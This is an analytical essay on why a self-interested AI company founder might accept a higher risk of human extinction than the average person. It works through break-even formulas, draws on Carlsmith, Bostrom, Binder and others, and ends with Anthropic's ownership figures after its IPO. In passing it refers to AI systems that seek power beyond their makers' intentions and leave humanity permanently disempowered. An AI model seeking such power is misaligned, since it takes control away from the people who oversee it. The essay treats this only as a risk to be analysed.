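# Why extinction costs an AI builder no more than anyone else while success pays far more

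## The argument and its break-even formula

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring very large benefits, but some researchers think it could also cause human extinction. A small number of people decide whether to build it. Here, an "AI builder" is a founder or chief executive who has a large personal stake in a company developing the most capable AI and a say in what the company builds. An AI builder would die in an extinction like anyone else, but would gain far more than anyone else if the technology worked.

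According to the payoff asymmetry argument, an AI builder who cares only about their own fortunes should accept a much higher risk of extinction than other people should, because extinction would be equally bad for everyone but success would benefit the builder far more. Builders don't want to die, which gives them a reason to be careful, but on this argument that reason is weaker than it looks. The conclusion follows even if the builder is sane, well informed and fond of living.

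### The premises

1. If advanced AI causes extinction, the builder loses one life, as everyone else does.
2. If advanced AI succeeds, the builder gains far more wealth and power than the average person.
3. A self-interested person takes a gamble when its expected value to them is higher than the value of declining it.
4. So the builder's break-even probability, the chance of extinction at which building and not building are equally good for the person choosing, is higher than the average person's.
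5. The builder has a say in the decision and the average person has almost none. The builder can therefore go ahead at levels of risk that make the gamble a bad one for nearly everybody else.

Expected value is the average result of a gamble over many repetitions. It equals the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of $50 has an expected value of $5. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applied this calculation to a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. On average, releasing it kills 8,000. Häggström gave that number serious weight but wouldn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about what to do when a minuscule probability multiplies an enormous loss. This problem mostly doesn't arise in the builder's private gamble, because the probabilities run from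 a few percent upward and the builder's own loss is a single life.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one deciding. For example, a factory owner may save money by dumping waste in a river that people downstream use. Extinction risk from AI is an externality because a builder who goes ahead exposes 8 billion other people to a danger they did not choose. Those people would also share in some of the benefits, so the argument depends on comparing thresholds rather than only adding up harms.

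"P(doom)" is the informal name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but people who quote a figure often have different catastrophes in mind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Catastrophe there meant that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems, which some humans might survive. When the engineer David Denkenberger posted *Quick polls on AGI doom* at the turn of 2026 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do), about 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count a loss of control to AI as doom. The builder's calculation uses the chance that everyone dies if this builder goes ahead, which is narrower than most of these definitions, so no published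 p(doom) can be used in it directly.

A p(doom) is a forecast, while a break-even probability depends on what a person wants, so two people with the same forecast can have very different break-even points. Häggström, borrowing from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Aaronson put his own at 2%.

### The formula

Utility measures how good an outcome is for a person, on a scale where death is 0 and the person's present life, continuing as it would without the new AI, is 1. U₀ is the utility of not building, Uₛ is the utility of success, and p is the probability of extinction.

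Not building gives U₀ for certain. Building gives Uₛ with probability 1 − p and death with probability p, so its expected utility is

(1 − p) × Uₛ + p × 0 = (1 − p) × Uₛ

and building is the better choice when

(1 − p) × Uₛ > U₀

Dividing by Uₛ and rearranging gives p < 1 − U₀/Uₛ. The right-hand side is the break-even probability:

p* = 1 − U₀/Uₛ

Since the present life counts as 1, the break-even probability of death is one minus the reciprocal of what success is worth. The formula is simpler in odds. If success adds g present lives to the one the person already has, the break-even odds of death against survival are g to 1. Someone who stands to gain half a life should accept odds of up to one to two, and someone who stands to gain nine lives should accept odds of up to nine to one.

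In an example with three people, success is worth 1.1 present lives to the average person, meaning a life one-tenth better than the current one. It is worth 1.5 present lives to a builder with a modest prize and 10 to one with a large prize.

| Person | Worth of success, in present lives | Break-even odds, death to survival | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1.1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
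| Modest-prize builder | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Large-prize builder | 10 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Now suppose the risk of extinction is 30%. The large-prize builder compares 0.7 × 10 = 7 with a present life of 1 and builds. The modest-prize builder compares 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 with 1 and also builds, though by a small margin. The average person gets 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 in place of 1, an expected loss of 0.23 present lives. Over 8 billion average people, the expected loss is 1.84 billion present lives, while the large-prize builder's expected gain is six.

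The private threshold is the break-even probability for the builder alone. The social threshold is the break-even probability for the population as a whole, found by adding up everyone's utilities. A few hundred builders with a utility of 10 barely affect a sum over 8 billion people at 1.1, so the social threshold is the average person's 9%. Below 9%, everyone gains by building, and the asymmetry does no harm. Above 90%, even the large-prize builder should refuse. All of the conflict lies in between, where building benefits the builder but harms the rest of the world. For the modest-prize builder, that zone is much smaller, from 9% to 33%.

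Häggström's opening example shows what happens when the asymmetry is absent. A taxi driver, stuck at a canal bridge that has started to lift, offers to jump the gap. Success saves five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. For a passenger with forty years left, or about 21 million minutes, saving five minutes justifies a risk of about one in four million if every minute counts equally. The driver's 1% is some 40,000 times too high. The driver should agree, having the same five minutes to gain and the same risk of death. But if somebody has promised the driver a fortune for reaching the far bank on time, the risk worth taking can rise to several percent or more for the driver, who would still die in a crash, while it stays the same for the passengers.

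The acceptable risk rises fastest when the value placed on success is low. Raising that value from 1.1 present lives to 1.5 adds 24 percentage points to the threshold, more than tripling it, while doubling the value from 10 lives to 20 adds only five points. A builder therefore doesn't need to place an enormous value on success to accept much more risk than everyone else would.

The algebra doesn't show that any real person values success at 10, or even at 1.5. In the standard theory of choice under risk, these numbers come from the gambles a person would accept, so saying that success is worth "ten present lives" to someone means that they would take a 90% chance of death to get it. That makes ten seem high, particularly for someone who is already rich and for whom another billion may change very little. The average person's 1.1 may also be too high. Plenty of people would turn down a 9%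 chance of dying for a life one-tenth better, and anyone who would turn it down values success below 1.1 on this scale. The formula converts a claim about how much someone values success into a claim about how much risk they would accept for it, so the claim about value needs separate evidence.

### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The builder is purely self-interested. Other people's deaths count for nothing, and that includes the deaths of the builder's own children.
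- There are two outcomes, success and extinction. A failure that kills a million people and leaves courts and markets standing has no place in the calculation.
- The alternative to building is that nobody ever builds.
- The gains arrive only after the danger has passed, so a builder who dies has enjoyed none of them.
- The builder has a correct estimate of p.

The argument depends more than it seems to on the assumption that the alternative to building now is never building. If the alternative is building later, the size of the prize can drop out altogether. Suppose building today carries a 30% risk, a few years of safety work would bring that down to 16%, and the delay reduces the value of success to the builder by some fraction d. Building today is worth 0.7 × Uₛ, and waiting is worth 0.84 × (1 − d) × Uₛ. Uₛ cancels, so either builder should wait unless the delay removes more than a sixth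 of the value of success, whether that value is 1.5 lives or 10. A greedy builder who can wait without losing that much has every reason to, because a bigger prize also means a bigger loss from dying.

So a selfish case for haste depends on the builder losing a lot by waiting, which can happen if a rival would get there first or if the builder is old. The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* considers a 55-year-old who can have AGI today with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years with a 1% risk. In 70 years this person would be 125, and so almost certainly dead. The post suggests that choosing AGI today might make selfish sense, because it offers an even chance of living for millennia in bliss, while waiting offers a near-certainty of another 15 to 50 years. It calls the same choice abhorrent from the standpoint of anyone who counts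 future generations.

The timing of the gains matters as well, and here the formula as written probably understates the builder's appetite for risk. Carlsmith pointed out that a company might profit from a system in the short term even if that system later turned on people. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) adds that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it. A builder could then enjoy years of wealth before the end, and the losing outcome would be worth more than zero. If D is the utility of a rich life that extinction cuts short, the break-even probability becomes

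p* = (Uₛ − U₀) / (Uₛ − D)

If D is 0.8, the modest-prize builder's threshold rises from 33% to 71%. If the good years before the end are worth more than the entire life the builder would otherwise have had, D exceeds 1 and no risk of extinction is high enough to deter a selfish builder.

Häggström observes that no reliable probabilities exist for new AI models. The nearest precedent, the first nuclear test in July 1945, is not encouraging. Before the test, three Manhattan Project physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and the people in charge risked their own lives along with everyone else's.

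Errors in p matter most near a builder's break-even point. A builder with a large prize who believes the risk is 10% when it's really 60% would have built even knowing the true figure, but one with a modest prize who believes it's 20% when it's really 40% has made a mistake by their own selfish standard. Errors also don't cancel out across builders. If several companies estimate the same danger differently, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead and also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the lot is worth.

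The probability p must cover the whole course of development. Häggström warns against applying an acceptable risk separately to each new model. At a 2% risk of extinction per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases. If the prize comes only at the end of such a series, the average person's 9% limit allows four releases, the modest-prize builder's 33% limit allows twenty, and the large-prize builder's limit allows 113.

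### Two early statements

Carlsmith and AI Impacts both set out the core of the argument in prose, without the formula. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to explain why anyone would deploy an AI system that might seek power in ways its makers never intended. Carlsmith's answer was partly ignorance and partly incentives. The incentives to deploy include profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery, the wish to solve social problems and the need to keep up with competitors. Among the incentives not to deploy, Carlsmith lists fear of harm to oneself and one's family separately from altruistic concern for society. Separating the two makes it easier to see how a choice can be rational for the person making it and terrible for everyone else. Carlsmith wrote that what a "less-than-fully altruistic actor" would accept is quite different from what human society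 would accept, let alone future generations.

Carlsmith answers in a footnote the obvious objection that nobody would knowingly risk their own death for a company. People have long risked their lives for power and glory, for their country, for a cause or ideology, and even for scientific discovery. The risk of death is therefore poor evidence that nobody will take an action, especially when the risk looks small and the upside great.

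This is right, and it shows that real people have break-even probabilities above zero. It's much weaker support for 90%, and Carlsmith didn't offer it as support for that figure, writing only of some actors accepting a risk that is "non-trivial (though probably not overwhelming)". Of the motives in the footnote, only power and glory fit the selfish builder in the formula. A soldier who dies for a country or a cause is close to the opposite of that builder, because the soldier gives something up for other people.

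Carlsmith also questioned how far a model of this kind applies. Drug companies face competition and rewards for being first, but the pharmaceutical industry has not obviously raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure keep minimum safety standards fairly high. Each of these makes the decision-maker bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on others.

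The AI Impacts page, written primarily by the researcher Katja Grace, considers a different decision-maker, one who cares about humanity, possibly a great deal. Its central example is someone who must either deploy the largest AI model to date or try to call the project off. They think models become dangerous at some scale but don't know which, and they see a 1% chance that this one will end humanity. They value humanity's future highly, though less than ten times as much as their own career.

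For someone who values humanity's future at less than ten careers, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career. Calling off the project would be a "huge hit" to their career, which surely means a loss of more than a tenth, so they deploy. If the hit amounted to half a career, they would have to value humanity's future at more than fifty careers before stopping made sense. Counting their own death as part of the loss changes little, because a 1% chance of dying is an expected loss of 1% of a life.

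In this example, an ordinary professional stake is sufficient if the probability of extinction is small enough. That makes Grace's version more robust than the large-prize case at low risks, but of little use at high ones. At a 50% chance of extinction, the same person would be weighing an expected loss of up to five careers, plus half of their own life, against one career. Only a very large prize could keep a builder going at that level, so the argument there depends on premise 2.

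### Why extinction is unlike carbon

Carlsmith and AI Impacts both describe extinction risk as an externality, and Carlsmith compares it with climate change. The comparison helps up to a point. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The emitter's own share is about a hundred-millionth of a dollar, or about a thousandth of a cent for someone who emits a thousand tonnes. That is too little to influence a selfish person, whose reasons to cut emissions have to come from a tax, a law or the neighbours' disapproval.

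A builder who causes an extinction bears the same fraction of the harm as a polluter, one part in 8 billion, but that part is the builder's whole life. Whether a harm deters somebody depends on how their own share compares with their own gain, not on the harm to everyone else. Almost any gain outweighs a hundred-millionth of a dollar, but a life is very hard to outweigh. So the fear of extinction should restrain a selfish builder far more than climate damage restrains a selfish polluter, and it's a mistake to expect AI companies to disregard extinction the way a power company disregards its emissions. Carlsmith also notes that the personal harm from a large enough AI failure could be high and in some cases immediate, while the harm of emissions to the emitter is generally small and delayed.

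The restraint weakens when responsibility is spread across many actors. One decision to deploy may add very little to the total danger, though Carlsmith notes that small risks taken by many actors can still add up to catastrophe. AI Impacts gives an extreme example, in which a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and believes that using such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity. Choosing the AI saves the customer $9,900 and adds only a tiny amount to the problem. That puts the customer in nearly the same position as the emitter, unlike the head of a company choosing whether to switch on the one system that might kill everybody. Real decisions at AI companies fall somewhere between these two cases, and the carbon comparison applies more when each decision adds less risk.

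A commenter on Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) tried to quantify how much selfishness matters in the two cases. The commenter assumed that the only outcomes were extinction and a bliss that spreads across the reachable universe, and that people could make the risk very low by waiting a long time. The commenter then gave "super rough guesses" of how low each kind of person would want the risk to be before switching the system on. The last column of the table below adds what each guess implies under the break-even formula, with waiting as the alternative.

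| Kind of person | Guess at acceptable risk | Implied worth of building now, if waiting is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong longtermist (gives enormous weight to distant future generations) | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0000000001 |
| Weak longtermist | 1 in 100,000 | 1.00001 |
| Average person | 1% | 1.01 |
| Altruist who counts only people now alive | 10% | 1.11 |
| Selfish researcher | 30% | 1.43 |
| Older selfish researcher who loves fame and power | 90% | 10 |

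The two selfish figures nearly match those for the modest-prize and large-prize builders. This is more a coincidence of round numbers than confirmation, since we can't learn what real researchers would accept from one person's guesses. The 1% for an average person matches the median answer in Denkenberger's polls on how large a p(doom) would make developing AGI unacceptable, but only five to seven people answered, all of them readers of forums that regularly discuss AI risk.

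The commenter was surprised at how little selfishness seemed to matter for AI. If an altruist thinks a carbon tax should be $100 a tonne, a selfish person should act as though the right tax were about 10 billion times lower, a gap of ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For AI, the gap between the altruist's 10% and the most selfish researcher's 90% is about one order of magnitude. The commenter reasonably concluded that the people taking the AI risk bear much more of it themselves.

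The contrast is real, but "one order of magnitude" understates the AI gap. A carbon price can fall tenfold any number of times, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%, so one that starts at 10% can rise at most tenfold. The altruist accepts odds of extinction of up to 1 to 9 and the fame-loving researcher up to 9 to 1, an 81-fold difference. With 8 billion people alive, the altruist would accept up to 800 million expected deaths and the researcher up to 7.2 billion.

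By the commenter's figures, concern for the distant future still matters far more than selfishness does. The figures for a strong longtermist and for an altruist who counts only the living differ by nine orders of magnitude, and the commenter concluded that this difference accounts for most of the disagreement over acceptable AI risk.

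## What a builder loses in an extinction

Some people would lose more than others in an extinction. A healthy 30-year-old may lose fifty years and a frail 85-year-old only a few, and some people's remaining years will be much better than others'. AI builders are mostly rich, and the rich tend to live longer and more comfortably than the poor, so a typical builder has more to lose than a typical person. Premise 1 of the argument counts deaths, which makes a builder's loss equal to anyone else's. Correcting the premise for these differences weakens the asymmetry a little.

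### Years left, and how good they are

The break-even formula sets everyone's present life at 1, so these differences appear in the value of success instead. If success gives everybody another 20 years, it triples the life ahead of someone with ten years left, so it is worth three present lives and the break-even probability is 67%. For someone with fifty years left, success is worth 1.4 present lives and the break-even probability is 29%.

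Quality of life works the same way. Suppose AI adds no years but makes everybody's life twice as good as a comfortable person's is now. The comfortable person breaks even at a 50% risk of extinction. Someone whose life is now half as good would see it become four times better, and breaks even at 75%. A healthy 40-year-old builder with a fortune has many years left and a good life already, so both factors put their break-even risk toward the low end, even before counting the higher price people put on staying alive as they get richer.

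In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want it sooner than those who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose. The old and sick also have less time to wait for a safer version.

Old age lowers the stakes for a builder mainly by leaving fewer years, and much less by making each year less valuable, so it's easy to exaggerate how little older builders have to lose. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. If we take their answers at face value, a year in their current health was worth at least eleven-twelfths of a healthy year to them, so a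 cure that added no time would justify at most about an 8% risk of death. People answering on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less.

Wealth can't reduce an AI builder's loss in an extinction, because everyone dies. In other disasters, money buys some protection: a rich person can move off a flood plain, pay for better doctors or stock a bunker. If a bunker saved its owner, the event wouldn't be an extinction, and the builder's calculation would change. If anything, wealth increases the builder's loss in an extinction, because the life that ends was a better one.

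The date of the extinction matters more to an old builder than to a young one. If it comes thirty years after the decision that caused it, a builder who was 75 when the decision was made will almost certainly have died of something else and lose nothing, while one who was 30 will lose the years they would have lived after 60.

### Bostrom's model for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century unless medicine changes drastically. So Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only people who already exist, and asks how high the risk of extinction could be before launching superintelligence shortened their lives on average.

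The choice is between launching immediately and never launching. The break-even probability is

p* = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where

- m₀ is a person's chance of dying in any one year without superintelligence,
- m₁ is that chance after a successful launch,
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, and
- q₁ is the quality of a year after a successful launch.

This is the earlier formula, p* = 1 − U₀/Uₛ, with quality-adjusted years in place of utility. If the chance of dying is the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so a 2.5% annual chance of dying gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The present life is then worth q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and success is worth q₁/m₁.

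Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For life after success, he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If quality of life stays the same, p* is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, p* would be 33%, the same as the modest-prize builder's threshold, because 60 years is 1.5 times 40. If those 60 years were also twice as good, p* would be 67%.

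Some readers thought the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, but replacing it with a million years only raises the threshold from 97% to 99.996%.

### A longer life for everybody

In this model success lengthens everybody's life, which weakens the asymmetry more than differences in age or comfort do. The table below combines these longer lives with the three standing examples. It uses their 1.1, 1.5 and 10 as multipliers on the quality of each year after success, so every year the large-prize builder then lives is ten times as good.

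| Person | No life extension | 60 years for all | 1,400 years for all, discounted at 3% a year | 1,400 years for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 9% | 39% | 49% | 97.4% |
| Modest-prize builder | 33% | 56% | 63% | 98.1% |
| Large-prize builder | 90% | 93% | 94% | 99.7% |

The average person and the large-prize builder disagree when the risk of extinction is between 9% and 90%. If everyone gets 1,400 years, they disagree only when it is between 97.4% and 99.7%. So at a 50% risk, a selfish builder who offers everyone 1,400 years is doing what a selfish average person would also want. The builder still gets a much bigger prize, but both prizes are so large compared with 40 years that the difference hardly affects the choice.

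This result depends heavily on how much people discount the future, as the third column shows. Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now, and a 1,400-year life is worth 1.8 times a 40-year one. The average person's threshold then drops to 49%, and much of the disagreement with the large-prize builder returns.

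Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though they would be indifferent if they valued every year equally. With a rate of decline taken from health economics, the 97% figure falls to about 93%, so discounting matters far more.

Life extension also has to reach everybody. If only the builder gets it, the average person stays at 9% while the large-prize builder rises to 99.7%, which is worse than having no life extension. One commenter wondered why the calculations always give everyone the longer life. Bostrom acknowledges that those who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but leaves this outside the paper's scope. The 97% is therefore a threshold for a typical living person and excludes the extra prize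 on which premise 2 depends.

Bostrom's remarks on distribution mostly concern the worst-off. Many policy analysts hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Since the poor, the old and the sick should accept more risk, giving them extra weight raises the risk that society as a whole should accept. Bostrom finds that the poor have fewer years left on average than the rich, although the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap.

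The interests of the dying are a serious argument for speed, but few dying people run AI companies. A rich, healthy builder who makes this argument is accepting a much higher risk of extinction than the builder's own life would justify.

### Objections to the 97%

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström called Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was shocked partly because Bostrom had done so much to persuade people that extinction would be uniquely bad, since it would prevent all future generations. The new paper leaves those generations for later work. Häggström expects this restriction to let Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever somebody objects to them.

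Häggström also argued that the model ignores what people want. Häggström thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom also says nothing about consent. Häggström wouldn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but would want at least a solid majority to agree first.

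The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the online replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A count of healthy years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children is a reason for delay, but that concern for one's ageing parents is a reason for haste. He also said that the person-affecting view might be a component of a more complete view, but was not one to endorse all things considered.

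Bostrom answered that the model is meant to show only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The paper also says it doesn't advocate any particular policy.

That answer is fair, and it also applies to selfish builders. Life expectancy isn't the same as utility, which reflects the gambles a person would accept. If Häggström is right about how most people would respond, the average person's threshold is far below 97%, and a shared life extension closes much less of the gap than the last column of the table suggests. The objection about future generations has less force against the selfish case, because a purely selfish builder doesn't count living strangers either. Consent affects what a builder is entitled to do but doesn't change the builder's private threshold.

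In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Another commenter pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent in the model to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the plan horrible, and that the gamble was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the plan would also produce very unequal outcomes.

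The comparison is a good test of what the formula measures. To a selfish person who doesn't know whether they will be among the survivors, the two deals are identical, because each gives them a 3% chance of living. Most people are horrified by the plan because they care about the 97% who would die.

Several commenters objected that AI is not the only route to a longer life. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life to 200 years, the threshold for a 1,400-year life would fall from 97% to 86%. If medicine alone reached 1,400 years, AI would add none. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer delay. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause once the system is ready rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary death rates fall that far, and to about 15 if people also discount the future half as steeply. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress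 is, which one commenter considered a glaring omission. Rich builders would probably get new treatments early, so they would have less reason than most to gamble on AI.

### When the alternative is building later

All these thresholds compare launching now with never launching. The researcher Damon Binder published a model in 2021 in which the alternative is to launch later, when the system is safer. In the model, each year of waiting cuts the risk of extinction by a fraction λ but carries a chance m of dying before the launch. Binder assumes that a good outcome matters so much that nothing before it counts, so the aim is to maximise the chance of reaching it.

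At a current risk of p, waiting a little longer does two things. It improves the chance of a successful launch, at a rate of λ × p a year. It also risks death before a launch that would have succeeded, at a rate of m × (1 − p) a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the time to launch comes when

λ × p = m × (1 − p), or p = m / (m + λ)

The acceptable odds of extinction are m to λ. As in the earlier example of waiting a few years for safety work, these odds don't depend on the size of the prize.

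In Binder's main example, λ is 10% and humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of going extinct from causes other than AI, so it should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. Binder pointed out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and their own yearly risk is higher. If they have a 1% yearly chance of dying, the threshold rises to about 9%. Binder was thinking of a government that fears nuclear war, but people in rich countries also have a 1% yearly chance of dying at around age sixty.

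The gap between 1% and 9% comes from the difference between mortal individuals and a species that could outlast them, not from profits. A 60-year-old AI builder and a 60-year-old bus driver are both mortal individuals, so the gap doesn't separate them.

Bostrom's version with waiting also counts the years lived before the launch. With 40 years left to live, 1,400 years to gain and safety improving by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, compared with 97% when the alternative was never launching. The threshold is so much lower because someone who waits a year still has a chance at the 1,400 years, and gives up only a year of protection from ordinary death, a risk of about 2.5%.

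At a 50% risk of extinction, waiting a year adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success and loses about 1.25 points to people dying first. At a 10% risk, it adds only 1 point and loses 2.25. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 20%.

Bostrom's appendices contain a formula for prizes of any size. Rearranging it gives the threshold with waiting as the old break-even probability multiplied by m/(m + λ), where m is a person's yearly chance of death. If m is 2.5% and λ is 10%, that factor is one-fifth.

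| Person | If the alternative is never | If the alternative is later | If the alternative is later and everyone gets 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 9% | 2% | 19% |
| Modest-prize builder | 33% | 7% | 20% |
| Large-prize builder | 90% | 18% | 20% |

Even an infinite prize wouldn't justify launching at an extinction risk above 20%, because the option to wait cuts the break-even probability to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and that can't exceed 100%. When there is no life extension to share, the large-prize builder still accepts about ten times as much risk as the average person, but the range they disagree about shrinks from 9–90% to 2–18%. When everyone gets the 1,400 years, that range almost disappears.

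For a young builder, a ceiling of 20% is probably far too high. Bostrom gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but real death rates start very low and climb with age. A healthy person in their early twenties has an annual risk of 0.07%, which puts the ceiling below 1%, close to Binder's figure for all humanity. The ceiling rises as the builder ages, but for decades the risk of dying gives a healthy person very little reason to hurry.

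Impatience gives builders a much stronger reason not to wait. If the prize is a better life as well as a longer one, every year of waiting postpones it, so they have to add a discount rate of 3% to m. The young builder's ceiling then rises to about 23%. A builder who fears losing the lead also has to count a further loss for each year of waiting.

In this model, a small sacrifice can greatly reduce the risk. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the selfish optimum by Bostrom's formula is to launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Someone willing to make that sacrifice could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

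The case for waiting depends on AI becoming safer in the meantime. For people with 40 years left to live and 1,400 to gain, Bostrom's threshold for immediate launch is a risk of 97% if safety work makes no progress, about 69% if it cuts the risk by 1% a year, 19% at 10% a year and 3% at 50% a year. A builder who expects little progress from waiting therefore has a selfish reason to launch at risks that a more hopeful builder would refuse.

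Faster safety progress could also backfire, according to Binder. Publishing a safety technique might lower the risk enough for a selfish developer to accept it but not enough that humanity should, prompting a launch that nobody would otherwise have made yet. For example, if a new technique cuts the risk from 12% to 6%, a selfish developer who accepts up to 9% would launch at once, even though humanity should wait until the risk is down to 1%.

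But in Binder's own model, that developer would have launched anyway about three years later, at 9%, which is worse. The technique does harm only if something, such as a new law or a change of heart, would have stopped the developer during those three years.

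## What success pays a builder

According to premise 2, success brings the builder far more wealth and power than it brings the average person. Outsiders usually have to guess how much, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had to disclose who owned what before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### The seven founders of Anthropic

Seven people left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to found Anthropic in January 2021. According to the company's filing, each held about 240 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company if all options and convertible notes become shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Each then sold about 3.38 million shares in the IPO and kept between 237 and 241 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

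The value of these stakes depends heavily on the date.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | One founder's remaining stake |
|---|---|---|
| May–June, last private funding round | $58.90 | $14 billion |
| November 18, offering price | $83.00 | $20 billion |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $20 billion |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $29 billion |

The November 24 price comes from Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, and the December 3 price from AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). Between those two days, each founder gained more than $9 billion on paper. Other AI shares did much worse that autumn. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5% between October 6 and November 20 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Selling 240 million shares at once would have driven the price down, so $29 billion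 is an upper estimate of what a founder's stake would have fetched on December 3.

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and did not specify when the money will be given or to whom. A founder who honours the pledge in full keeps about $5.8 billion at the December 3 price. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already moved about 2% of his original holding (4.6 million shares, worth about $560 million) into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants but no longer own the money.

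The pledge may be evidence of how much the founders care about other people. But it reduces the selfish prize by less than the 80% suggests, because a founder can revoke it and would still be a billionaire after keeping it.

### Stakes and control at other companies

Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a separate company they formed together holds a single special share with 50.1% of the shareholder votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

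The heads of other leading AI companies are in very different positions.

| Company | Head | Personal stake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% of SpaceX before it took over xAI | About 79% of votes before the takeover |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 60% of votes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | About 1.4% | Shares 50.1% of votes with six others |
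| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Received no shares in the October 2025 restructuring | A non-profit foundation appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Not public | The founders of Google hold most votes in its parent, Alphabet |

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, as Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. If Musk still owned about 40% at the time, his stake was worth about $700 billion, more than twenty times what an Anthropic founder has. But SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and most of Meta's income comes from advertising, so AI accounts for only part of either fortune.

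Altman told US senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The listing would be an obvious time to give him equity. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and now runs it as an employee. Any Alphabet shares he holds would rise with Google's whole business.

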